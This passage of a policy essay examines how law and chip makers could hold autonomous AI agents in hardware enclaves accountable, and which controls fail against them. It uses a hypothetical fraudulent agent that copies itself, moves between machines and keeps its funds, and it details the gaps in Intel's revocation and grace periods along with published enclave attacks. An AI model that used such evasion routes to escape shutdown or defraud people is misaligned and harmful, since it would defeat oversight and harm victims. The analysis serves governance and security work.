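A court has to know which agent to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often several running programs based on different models. If a court penalised the agent in the invented fraud, the agent could start a copy with the same memory and send the ether to a new address. To the next buyer, the copy would effectively be the same fraudster, but it would have no record.

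Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to "phoenix" companies, which close to escape their debts and reopen under another name. People can't easily do this because it is hard to change one's body and relationships, but the law would have to deter agents from changing identity. One approach is to require a large deposit for each agent, which the agent loses if it breaks the rules. Another is to respond to a violation by scrutinising the agent's supervisors, its colleagues and any later agents from the same source more closely. The second approach makes copying less useful, but it also penalises agents that did nothing wrong.

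Even if a court punished the right agent, the penalty might not deter it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that an AI without property has nothing to lose, and that giving AIs rights such as owning property would let the law deter them as it deters people and companies. But fines deter people because they expect to pay them and mind paying. An agent would respond only if it knew about the penalty and its instructions gave it a reason to avoid it. Fines also would not deter an agent if no court could take its money, as with the invented agent's ether.

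A penalty that deters nobody can still be useful. Leibo and colleagues say it can remove a faulty agent, satisfy people's desire for justice and correct the agent's behaviour. Removal is the most promising of these for an irrevocable agent, because suppliers can remove it without its cooperation. Correction is the least promising because nobody can change the agent's sealed code, although the agent might learn something when suppliers refuse to deal with it.

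### Giving an abandoned agent a new owner

The law could find an owner for an ownerless agent instead of treating the agent as a person. Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that property law already has suitable rules for this. He is concerned about tax as well as harm. If no one could trace the owner of a program that prepared tax returns, its income might go untaxed, and it could undercut competitors whose owners pay tax. Fagan disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that when one agent creates another without being told to, nobody owns the new one.

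Fagan's main example is a hypothetical program, Orphan AI. A company, Parent, Inc., builds it to look for inventions that could connect existing patents, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI uses some of these inventions to start its own company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical diagnostic software. Current US law probably wouldn't let this continue. A corporation needs human directors, and a limited liability company with no members has a 90-day grace period, after which its legality is uncertain. Fagan supposes that the law has changed so that he can ask who would own the proceeds.

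Orphan AI has a known maker, Parent, so Fagan applies accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it. A newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest usually belongs to the owner of the money that earned it. An independent agent doesn't fit these cases well, because it may operate far from its maker and have little in common with anything its maker owns. Fagan finds the closest match in mixed goods, where the product goes to whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but it couldn't have done either if Parent hadn't built it, so he gives everything to Parent. He also argues that companies would invest less in useful agents if they couldn't keep what the agents earned.

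Parent also remains liable for what Orphan AI did under its instructions, whether the law treats the program as a tool or as an agent. Parent might argue that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented what happened once Orphan, Inc. was running. Fagan replies that courts could hold Parent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

Accession doesn't help if nobody can trace an agent to its maker. The maker may have lost track of it or hidden the connection, or another agent may have created it without leaving a link. In most such cases Fagan would apply first possession, which gives an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, to the first person to take control of it. If the agent is on a server that only one firm uses, he would give the agent to that firm instead. A cloud company that rents machines to the public has no special claim, so an agent there would go to the first party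 to gain decrypted access and take custody of it.

Fagan would have a government or charity pay a bounty for an agent that costs more to capture than it is worth. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned objects controlled by AI, such as delivery robots, to the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades, which probably descend from abandoned pets and are now the target of eradication programmes.

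First possession is a poor fit for irrevocable agents because it requires decrypted access, so the new owner would be whoever broke the enclave. A bounty would then pay people to defeat protections that honest users of the same chips rely on. The rule works better for agents that their makers lost than for ones they sealed. It also assumes that the agent is property, although a US appeals court held in 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that the government could block under sanctions law.

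Even if someone captured the agent in the hypothetical fraud, the law would need a rule for its debts. The agent owes the buyers $600,000 and holds $500,000. A new owner who inherited the debt would lose $100,000, so nobody would claim the agent without a bounty larger than that. A new owner who didn't inherit it would keep money that came from the victims. The law could avoid both results by borrowing from salvage, the practice of rewarding people who recover lost property. If the finder kept a tenth of the agent's money, or $50,000, and the rest went to the buyers, each buyer would get $900. Under any of these rules, the buyers could still sue the original deployer for the remainder if someone traced that person.

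Fagan also considers giving the agent legal personhood so that it can pay its own taxes and damages. He concludes that this wouldn't make ownerless agents any easier to trace. An AI with legal status could create untraceable agents that collect payments and secretly pass them on, as a dishonest person does now.

### Whether personhood would protect deployers

Critics such as Qu and colleagues also worry that an agent's legal status could shield its deployer, who could take the profits from the agent's work and then say the agent was liable when victims sought compensation. Companies already give their owners some protection of this kind, but a company has human directors, and a court can sometimes make its owners pay when they have abused that protection. An agent that was a legal person might have neither safeguard.

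Both sides of this dispute can cite Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for business, the *peculium*, and the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", which would require agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause. This answers the objection that an agent may have nothing to pay with, but critics fear the limit on liability. Suppose the deployer in the invented fraud were rich, well known and had put $100,000 into such a fund. If the law copied the Roman limit, each buyer would get $200, even though the deployer could afford to repay the full $1,200.

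A legislature could require the fund without the limit, so that the agent's money would be used first and the deployer would remain liable for the rest. In at least one version of their scheme, Leibo and colleagues would pursue a human operator whenever one can be found, and would hold the agent itself responsible mainly when none can. The objection is therefore stronger against a carelessly written law than against their proposal. California's Assembly Bill 316 already restricts one kind of defence in AI cases (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*).

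The effect on anonymous deployers is harder to fix. An ownerless agent currently has trouble doing ordinary business because it can't sign an enforceable contract or own property in its own name. If the law gave it those abilities so that courts had something to take, it would also be easier to use for earning money without being found, while victims would benefit only if the agent had assets that a court could reach.

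Holding the agent itself answerable would not work for many agents. Automaton, Sigil Wen's self-funding agent, stops when its balance reaches zero, so a court that emptied its wallet would only cause the same shutdown that a bad month could. Once its money was gone, the agent could not compensate its victims and would have nothing more to lose.

### Laws that rule out AI personhood

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed Australian government study of agents that deal with one another across organisations, but it does not address personhood. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues sort these systems by how much common governance they have. In some, one organisation governs every agent, and in others, several organisations agree on rules. In the third group, called open environments, agents operate on public infrastructure with no central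 authority. They find that control moves further out of the deploying organisation's reach at each stage. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study and released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Blycha and colleagues conclude that existing law can deal with harm when an agent has a principal who bears obligations and can be pursued by victims. Personhood becomes an issue when there is no such principal, either because someone set the agent up to act for itself or because it has outlived or become detached from its human. They call this "a question for legal scholarship and lawmakers". They also find that nobody has the standing to issue and revoke agent identities across an open population. Until somebody does, revoking an agent's title could not work as a penalty. They say their registration scheme could attach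 obligations to an agent without redesign if the law ever recognised one as a person.

Several US states have already decided against legal recognition for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious or include related provisions. Four of the bills have become law.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
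|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, and to animals, inanimate objects and the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI, and to land, weather and plants, among other things | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Defines legal personhood to exclude AI (SB 837) | Signed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny personhood to AI (HB 3546) | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; received a favourable report in April |
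| Ohio | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood (HB 469) | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Pending in June 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Similar bill | Under consideration in April 2026 |

Sources disagree about whether Tennessee's bill has been signed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it after the legislature adjourned on 23 April. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) supports the second account, reporting that the bill had passed the legislature by 20 April.

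The sponsors' stated reasons concern rights more than ownerless agents. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Cody Maynard, a sponsor in Oklahoma, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Terjesen and Ryall's opinion article *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026) defends the laws as drawing a line that philosophy, law and common sense all require.

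The Regulatory Review calls the laws banning AI personhood premature and objects that they settle the matter permanently. A later legislature could repeal them, but a state with a ban would have to reverse it before trying even a limited form of personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* also advises lawmakers to wait, arguing that legal personhood for AI has potential benefits as well as drawbacks.

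The bans would block the default legal status that Leibo and colleagues propose, and the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want as a basis for deterrence. They would probably affect the other remedies much less. A court can seize a wallet without treating the program that controls it as a person, and Fagan's rules already treat the agent as property. According to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*, Ohio's bill would also deny AI the legal rights of a property owner. Under that bill, the $500,000 in the hypothetical wallet couldn't belong to the agent. The buyers would have one fewer rival claim to defeat, but would still need someone who could move the ether.

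## Whether chip makers can act as a kill switch

No court can make the sealed program in the invented fraud transfer its ether, but the program runs in an enclave on a chip from a large company with a known address. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each certify that their enclaves are genuine, and each can withdraw that certification. If withdrawing it stopped the agent, a few companies would hold a kill switch for every irrevocable agent that relies on an enclave, and a court would know which company to order to use it.

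Intel's public documentation is detailed enough to test whether a chip maker can act as a kill switch. Intel can stop other people from trusting a machine, which may prevent an agent from recovering its secrets after a restart or from winning cautious customers. But this doesn't stop a program that is already running. AMD and Nvidia also certify the keys in their own chips, but Intel's dates and grace periods may not apply to them.

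### How a quote leads back to Intel

A relying party who receives a quote needs to know whether a genuine processor produced it and whether that processor has its security fixes.

To show that a processor is genuine, Intel uses a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that vouch for a key. Intel (2020) sets out the chain for SGX, an enclave technology that protects part of a program. TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), relies on the same root. The chain has four links:

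1. Each machine has its own key, which vouches for the key that signs its quotes. The machine's key depends on the processor and on the versions of its security-critical components, so it changes when the owner installs certain fixes.
2. Intel issues a certificate for the machine's key, valid for about seven years.
3. An intermediate authority within Intel signs that certificate. Intel runs one authority for machines with a single processor and another for machines with several.
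4. Intel's root certificate vouches for both intermediate authorities. It expires at the end of 2049.

Intel can break this chain by revoking a certificate, which means declaring that people should no longer trust it. The root authority and the two intermediate authorities each publish a list of the certificates they have revoked. A relying party that finds the machine's certificate on one of these lists should reject the machine's quotes.

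The processor's security fixes are checked separately. An enclave is only as safe as its trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software it depends on for its security. For each type of processor, Intel publishes a signed table of security levels, each with a minimum version number for every component. The relying party goes down the table to the first level that the machine meets and reads the status listed for that level.

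A sample table from Intel lists two levels that differ only in the version of one component. If everything else matches, a machine with version 11 or later is "UpToDate", and one with versions 5 to 10 is "OutOfDate". A machine with version 4 meets neither level, so Intel doesn't support it. Intel can also mark a level "Revoked", which it defines to mean that the platform is not trustworthy.

Intel publishes these judgements but doesn't enforce them. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, anyone can verify a quote, anywhere, and decide what to check. Intel suggests a policy that looks at the machine's status, the date of its latest security level and any relevant security advisories. A relying party might reject every machine that isn't fully up to date, or accept an out-of-date one because the missing fixes concern minor flaws.

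Relying parties also use stored copies of Intel's tables and revocation lists instead of asking Intel about each quote. Intel requires them to do this and to refresh the copies at least every 30 days. If a key service downloads the lists on 1 March and Intel revokes a machine's certificate on 2 March, the service could go on accepting the machine until 31 March without breaking Intel's rules.

### How Intel responds to a flaw

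Intel responds to security flaws with a process called TCB recovery, which it tries to carry out twice a year. These recoveries are more like routine maintenance than emergency measures. For example, Intel plans one for a flaw in its Xeon 6 server processors that it rates medium severity, at 4.3 out of 10.

*Infrastructure Setup* and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describe the steps:

1. Intel learns of a flaw in one of the components and prepares a fix.
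2. On the day it makes the flaw public, Intel publishes a new table that marks machines without the fix as out of date. Relying parties can use the table at once if they ask for the "early" version.
3. The machine's owner installs the fix. For some fixes, the owner has to close every SGX enclave on the machine and start them all again. Others require new firmware and a reboot. Some TDX fixes can take effect while virtual machines keep running, if the host's software supports this.
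4. If the fix changed the machine's firmware, the owner registers the machine with Intel again and gets a new certificate.
5. Twelve months after disclosure, the new table becomes the default. Relying parties who never asked for the early version now also see unpatched machines as out of date.

The last step used to come much sooner. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), a post for the security company Fortanix, describes how Intel lengthened the delay.

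| Recovery | Flaws made public | How long the older table stayed valid |
|---|---|---|
| Those before March 2024 | Various dates | At most 6 weeks |
| March 2024 | 12 March 2024 | Up to 6 months |
| November 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 12 months |
| Number 19 | 13 May 2025 | 12 months, to 13 May 2026 |
| Number 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 months, to 12 August 2026 |
| Number 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 12 months, to 10 February 2027 |

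Beekman objected that a host could leave a known flaw unfixed for a year without its customers knowing. Both the old and new tables carried valid Intel signatures, and the signatures alone didn't show which was current. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed version numbers that relying parties can use to require a recent table. Fortanix sells products that enforce this requirement, but the problem Beekman describes follows from Intel's own schedule.

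Intel says it allows a grace period because immediately marking unpatched machines "out of date" might force a relying party to deny service to a large share of its customers.

Even with the grace period, a mistake by Intel can affect many owners who have done nothing wrong. In May 2025, Intel made its early table too strict for several types of processor, so their owners needed a firmware update to get the best result when a less disruptive fix should have been enough. Intel planned to correct the table in August.

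A downgrade, which marks a whole security level out of date, is a poor way to deal with a dangerous agent because of the grace period. Relying parties would see no change for a year unless they had chosen the early table. Revoking one machine's certificate would be faster, because relying parties would learn of it the next time they refreshed their revocation lists.

### What happens to an agent that is already running

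If Intel revokes the certificate of the machine that runs the fraudulent agent, or marks the machine's security level out of date, it updates a published list or table that relying parties read. Neither step sends anything to the machine, so the program inside the enclave can keep running with its wallet key, memory and passwords. This conclusion comes from how the procedure works, not from a test on a live agent's machine.

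The host could still stop the program. For example, an owner who installs the fix after a downgrade may have to close the enclave. But the owner can also ignore the downgrade and leave everything running.

A service that checks quotes may refuse to deal with the agent once its machine is revoked. A key service, which stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs in sound enclaves, would normally reject a revoked machine. A customer's wallet software, another company's agent, or a model company that serves only attested programs might do the same. A service that asks for a new quote with every connection would notice the revocation as soon as it refreshed its lists, but a depositor who checked a quote once, saved the agent's address and never checked again would not.

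The outcome is less certain for a machine that is merely out of date. Under recovery number 20, a key service using the early table would have classed an unpatched machine as out of date from 12 August 2025, and one using the default table would have done so from 12 August 2026. A service whose policy accepts out-of-date machines would never have refused the agent.

Blockchains would still accept the agent's transfers if Intel revoked the certificate for the machine's key. The agent signs transfers with its wallet key, which is unrelated to the machine's key and has no certificate from Intel, and the network checks only that signature and the balance. The agent would therefore keep control of its ether, and of its stablecoin until the issuer froze it.

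Developers can write a smart contract that requires a valid attestation quote before it pays out. Such a contract acts as a relying party, but someone has to keep supplying it with Intel's latest lists. It also protects only its own funds and can't affect an ordinary wallet.

In the invented fraud, neither the 500 buyers nor the agent's suppliers asked for a quote, so revoking the machine's certificate would have changed almost nothing. Revocation would do more damage to an honest trading agent, whose depositors rely on the quote as proof that its deployer can't take their money. The chip maker has the most power over agents whose customers check carefully, so a fraudster can avoid much of that power by choosing customers who don't check.

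### Restarting and moving to another machine

An agent is more vulnerable when it stops, because it has to recover its secrets before it can continue. Whether it can depends on where they are stored.

SGX lets a program encrypt stored data with a key that only the same processor can reproduce. If the agent stores its secrets this way, a restarted copy of its program on the same machine can read them without sending a quote to anyone, so revocation wouldn't prevent the restart. But if a key service holds the secrets, the restarted program has to send it a new quote. The service might refuse because the machine's certificate has been revoked, and some designs also let it refuse a particular program under rules that the service's members set.

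When an agent moves to another machine, the key service that holds its secrets needs to check the new machine, which has its own certificate. If that certificate is in good standing, the old machine's status is no reason to reject the agent.

| What the agent does | Who checks it | Effect of revoking its machine's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | Nobody | None |
| Makes an ordinary blockchain transfer | The network, which checks the wallet signature | None |
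| Restarts on the same machine with its secrets stored there | Possibly nobody | Possibly none |
| Restarts and asks a key service for its secrets | The key service | Probably a refusal |
| Moves to another machine | Whoever holds the secrets | None, if the new machine is in good standing and the secrets are still available |
| Seeks a new customer who checks quotes | The customer | Probably a refusal |

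If an agent keeps the only copy of its key in the enclave's working memory, any restart would cut off its access to its money, even if nobody had revoked anything. Some of Intel's fixes require the owner to close every enclave on a machine, so ordinary maintenance is probably a more common danger to a badly designed agent than a hostile chip maker.

An agent that needs to keep passing checks has to move to newer machines as its old ones age. Intel stops assessing a processor for flaws at the end of the processor's servicing lifetime. After the next recovery, machines with that processor can't get a positive result, however well their owners have maintained them. The fraudulent agent has enough money to run for almost four times as long as a machine's certificate lasts, and it could run on an obsolete machine for those years if its customers never checked.

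### One certificate or a whole security level

Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 machines with the same type of Intel processor, each running ten customers' programs, for 10,000 programs in total. The company has installed the latest security fix on 600 of the machines, and the fraudulent agent is running on one of the other 400.

| What Intel does | Machines affected | Programs affected | How the agent could regain its standing |
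|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes one machine's certificate | 1 | 10 | Move to any of the 999 others |
| Marks the unpatched level out of date | 400 | 4,000 | Wait for the host to install the fix, or move to one of the 600 |
| Marks every existing level for this processor type out of date | 1,000 | 10,000 | Wait for a new fix, or move to another type of processor |

Revoking one certificate affects nine uninvolved programs as well as the agent. Marking the unpatched level out of date affects 3,999 uninvolved programs and would also change the status of other companies' machines with the same processor and missing fix. Intel could do still more damage by revoking an intermediate authority's certificate, which would affect every machine with a certificate from that authority.

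The smallest of these measures is also the easiest to escape. If Intel revoked 20 machines and the agent moved each time, up to 180 other programs could no longer be verified, and the agent could be on a twenty-first machine. Even removing one machine may take several steps, because Intel issues certificates for the different security levels at which the machine can run. Intel can also mark the processor as revoked, in which case Intel's registration service will reject the machine, and the chip could still compute but strangers could no longer verify it.

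That loss could give hosts a reason to avoid dangerous customers. But a host can't see what its customers' enclaves are doing, and the nine bystanders in this example would suffer for a choice they didn't make.

Intel's tools are imprecise because they apply to whole machines. Intel publishes the status of a few individual enclave programs that it issues itself, such as the one that signs quotes, but not of its customers' programs.

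Relying parties can be more precise, because a quote contains the fingerprint of the agent's code. A key service could refuse that fingerprint on any machine without affecting the other nine programs. This would work particularly well against an irrevocable agent with no route for updates, since its code and fingerprint can't change. Its deployer could still launch a slightly altered copy with a different fingerprint.

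Intel would also need help to find the right machine, because relying parties check quotes themselves and Intel doesn't necessarily see them. Someone who had received a quote from the agent could give Intel the accompanying certificate, which includes an identifier unique to the machine. If the agent never produced a quote for outsiders, they would have no certificate to give.

### Who could order a revocation

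Intel can revoke a certificate without anyone's permission because it controls the root key, and relying parties' software would reject a listed machine whatever Intel's reason. But Intel's stated reasons concern security. It begins a recovery when it learns of a flaw, and its tables can refer to the advisories that explain a machine's status. Recoveries 17 to 21, from 2024 to 2026, all dealt with flaws in Intel's own products. Fraud on a fully patched machine wouldn't be such a flaw, so Intel would have to change its policy or interpret it more broadly to revoke a certificate for fraud.

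A court might order Intel to act, but the 500 buyers would have to explain why a company that did nothing wrong should disable a machine that other customers use, when doing so wouldn't halt the agent or release its ether. Orders to the host and the stablecoin issuer would accomplish more. The buyers would have most reason to turn to Intel if they couldn't find the host, but Intel may not know who the host is either, because people can get certificates for single-processor machines without a subscription or registering first.

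Sanctions or export law could also matter. Intel provides a service when it registers machines and issues certificates, and a government might forbid it from providing that service to someone on a sanctions list. A government might also want Intel to disown a processor smuggled into a forbidden country. Both measures would depend on who had the machine or where it was, so they wouldn't help with a fraudulent agent on a lawfully owned server in California. Intel's technical documentation doesn't resolve whether either body of law obliges a chip maker to revoke certificates it has already issued.

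It is also unclear whether Intel, AMD or Nvidia has ever revoked a key because of what a program was doing. Intel's table of recoveries doesn't help, because it covers flaws in types of processor and leaves out individual certificates. The revocation lists would also be hard to interpret, because they identify machines and not the programs that ran on them. So the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it has never happened, and no evidence of what a chip maker would do under pressure.

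There is little public information even on how Intel deals with a stolen machine key, which is the situation revocation is meant for. Mithril Security, a company that works on enclaves, predicts in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that Intel would revoke compromised processors and that relying parties would then reject them automatically. On Intel's forum, Elod asked in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* which recovery procedures Intel supports after such a theft, how long they take and when relying parties would begin to reject the stolen key. The page lists no replies, though Intel may have answered elsewhere. Someone planning to use revocation against an agent would want to know the same things.

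### What it would mean for other users

Using revocation against agents could weaken confidential computing, which protects data inside enclaves while a program uses it. A hospital might use an enclave so that it doesn't have to trust a cloud company's staff with patients' records. It already has to trust Intel to judge whether a processor is secure. If Intel also revoked machines because of what people ran on them, the hospital would depend on Intel's judgement of other customers' conduct too, and on the judgement of any government that could pressure Intel. An official could silence a banned newspaper's agent with the same procedure a court would use against a fraudster.

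Revoking certificates as punishment would also make the revocation lists less informative. At present, a relying party who sees a revoked certificate can treat the machine as insecure. If some revocations were punishments, the relying party wouldn't know whether an attacker had the machine's key or another user's program on the machine had broken the law. Some relying parties would start to ignore revocations, and they might then accept quotes from machines that attackers controlled.

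Supporters of such a power can reply that chip makers already have it, and would still have it if they promised not to use it against criminals. Revoking a certificate also doesn't expose anything inside an enclave. The hospital's records would stay secret, although the hospital might lose the ability to prove to others that its machine was sound. Requiring a court order, published reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse harder.

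These safeguards would help against arbitrary use, but they wouldn't make revocation more effective. The agent could keep running and keep its ether, and it might move to another machine, while bystanders would lose their trusted status. That is a lot of harm for a measure that mainly warns people who check quotes. Chip makers could give the same warning with less harm by publishing a separate list of machines or programs that a court had found to be involved in wrongdoing. A security revocation would then still indicate a security problem. Relying parties could follow or ignore the second list, and people like the 500 buyers would never look at either one.

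## What changes when an enclave is broken

Intel can stop vouching for the machine that runs the fraudulent agent, but it can't take the wallet key out of the enclave. Someone who breaks the enclave can take the key, and researchers have done this repeatedly. So arguably no agent in an enclave is irrevocable, because someone with cheap equipment and access to the server room could take it over. Whether this gives society any control over such agents depends on who breaks in and what they want.

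### What researchers have broken

In 2022, researchers obtained the secret key to Secret Network, a blockchain that people were using to hide the contents of their transactions. The network stored the same key in the enclave of every computer that ran it. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how the researchers bought a machine with a publicly known flaw, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions and extracted the key. They could have used it to read every private transaction since the chain began.

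The network's developers blocked new machines on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Users' funds were generally safe because the key protected privacy, not balances. But nobody can establish whether someone else took the key during those weeks. An attacker who joined the network before the block could finish extracting the key at home, even years later. The developers estimated that 4% of the registered machines had been potentially vulnerable, but this leaves out anyone who deliberately avoided the public record. An agent's wallet key controls its balance, so the possible theft of that key would also put its depositors' money at risk.

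In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that involve fitting a small device inside a server. According to Secret Network, WireTap's researchers demonstrated their attack on four blockchain projects. Secret Network was one of the four, and it told its users that their data and funds were safe. Another was Phala, whose network hosted the Spore.fun agents. TEE.fail worked on newer servers, and its researchers said they extracted secret attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). With such a key, an attacker can run a program outside any enclave and still produce an attestation quote that relying parties accept.

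Some attacks published in 2026 required only control of the host's software. Tom's Hardware reported that one of these, Fabricked, lets a malicious host read and change the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from an AMD server processor. Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, worked against SEV-SNP in laboratory tests (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*). Physical attacks on newer servers also got cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device built from $159 of parts and requires one brief visit to the server.

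| Attack | Products | What the attacker needed | Equipment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX.fail, 2022 | Intel SGX | An unpatched machine of their own | A widely available, inexpensive PC | *How Stuff Gets eXposed* |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | Under $50 | SecurityWeek; The Hacker News |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical access | About $1,000 | The Hacker News |
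| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, Nvidia's protected graphics chips | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The Hacker News |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None | Tom's Hardware |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | One generation of AMD server chips | Software alone | None | *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* |
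| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | De Meulemeester and colleagues |
| Mior and Skyfall, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None reported | Khandelwal |

### What the chip makers promise

Chip makers treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel had taken the same view of Battering RAM and WireTap, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. The researchers who discovered Battering RAM told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix it.

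According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, customers don't have to trust the hosting company's software, but they do have to trust the company not to attack the hardware. That may be reasonable for a hospital that has a contract with a large cloud provider. It is a serious gap in the protection of an irrevocable agent, because the host is one of the parties the agent is supposed to lock out.

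Chip makers try to fix flaws that a host could exploit through software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports fixes for one of these. AMD sometimes goes further than it has promised. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists fixes for an attack that requires physical access. Intel also offers a stronger memory-protection mode on some recent processors, which helps against Battering RAM. In that mode, the DDRop device could still make a virtual machine launched by the attacker pass as a trusted one, but it couldn't read other customers' machines.

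The remaining physical weakness may last for years. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Older chips will also stay in service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX after its next generation of server processors but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

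### Two holders of one key

Someone who extracts an agent's wallet key gets a copy, and the agent still has its own. Both can now spend the money and sign messages in the agent's name. If both try to spend the same money, the blockchain accepts whichever transfer arrives first.

Outsiders may not notice that an enclave has been broken. One DDRop demonstration, on TDX's default setting, copied a protected machine's memory and then restored it, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. If $500,000 left the fraudulent agent's wallet, the buyers couldn't tell from the ledger whether the agent had spent it, the host had stolen it or the deployer had regained access and taken it.

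Wrongdoers can exploit that doubt. A host who robbed an agent could say that the agent had made a bad purchase, and a deployer who had hidden a back door in the agent's code could blame an intruder. Investigators might still learn the truth by tracing the money to whoever exchanged it for dollars.

An impostor may not need the agent's key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that, with a common way of connecting to enclaves, a customer could check a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send data to a different machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this.

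An agent that can move between machines is harder to stop, but it can also be easier to rob. Secret Network gave every machine the same key, so one weak machine was enough to expose the whole network. An agent that can restart on any of 1,000 machines has a similar problem if its key service will release the wallet key to each of them. An attacker needs to own or break only one machine that passes the service's check.

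### Who might open the machine

Suppose four different people get physical access to the machine that runs the fraudulent agent, and each has a working attack.

| Who breaks in | Is the agent stopped? | Is it copied? | Is it impersonated? | Does anyone become accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief | Only if it runs out of money | Its key, and perhaps its memory | Whenever the thief uses the key | The thief for the theft, if caught |
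| A dishonest host | If the host wishes, but the host could already cut the power | The same | Whenever the host uses the key | The host for the theft, if someone can find it and prove what it did |
| The original deployer | If the deployer wishes | The same | Possibly for years | Only if someone discovers that the deployer is back in control |
| Police with a warrant | Yes, if they choose | The same | Only as far as the law allows | The police for their own conduct; the deployer if the memory holds a clue |

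The thief is the worst of the four for the 500 buyers. A court could have the stablecoin frozen and pay each buyer $800 if it were still in the wallet. A thief would empty the wallet before anyone could ask for this. The agent might then stop, because it could no longer pay its $50 a day, but the buyers would have lost their best chance of getting any money back.

A dishonest host already has physical access to the server and controls the software that several of these attacks require. Even if it kept the full $50 a day, it would need 27 years to earn what is in the wallet. A large cloud company would risk its reputation and prosecution by stealing the money. An anonymous person who rents out one server risks much less, so an agent that moves to such hosts to avoid large companies may be in more danger.

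A deployer who rented the machine has no more access to it than any other customer. But a deployer who owns the machine could recover the key, so depositors would have to trust the deployer not to take their money, which the enclave was meant to make unnecessary. The deployer could become the agent's operator again while still claiming to have no control. An honest deployer who regretted the fraud could use the same access to repay the buyers. In either case, outsiders would see only payments with a valid signature.

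Of the four, only the police could break in under a court's supervision. They could move the ether as well as the stablecoin, which would raise each buyer's share from $800 to $1,000. They would have to break in while the agent was running, since cutting the power might destroy the only copy of the key. They would also need to know where the machine was, have authority there and find specialists who could carry out the attack. If the machine also ran programs for nine other customers, as in the earlier example, the police might expose those customers' secrets too.

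Police who opened the enclave wouldn't necessarily learn who launched the agent. The agent's memory might hold an email address or an early instruction that leads to the deployer, but an earlier intruder could have planted it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way an attacker might reach a server, and a government hunting for a dissident could use the same route.

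### Whether fragility makes irrevocability an illusion

The argument from fragility is a valid objection to what builders promise. If an agent's host can stop, change and rob it with a $159 device, or with software alone, the agent isn't irrevocable, whatever its attestation quote shows. "Nobody can take your money" then means only that nobody can take it without access to the machine or a flaw in the chip to exploit.

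A court can stop such an agent by breaking its enclave only if someone finds the machine before the agent moves and has an attack that works on that processor with its current settings. A host willing to help can turn the machine off, so a break adds little to the power to halt an agent. It does give access to the agent's money, memory and name, and a thief can use that access as well as a court can.

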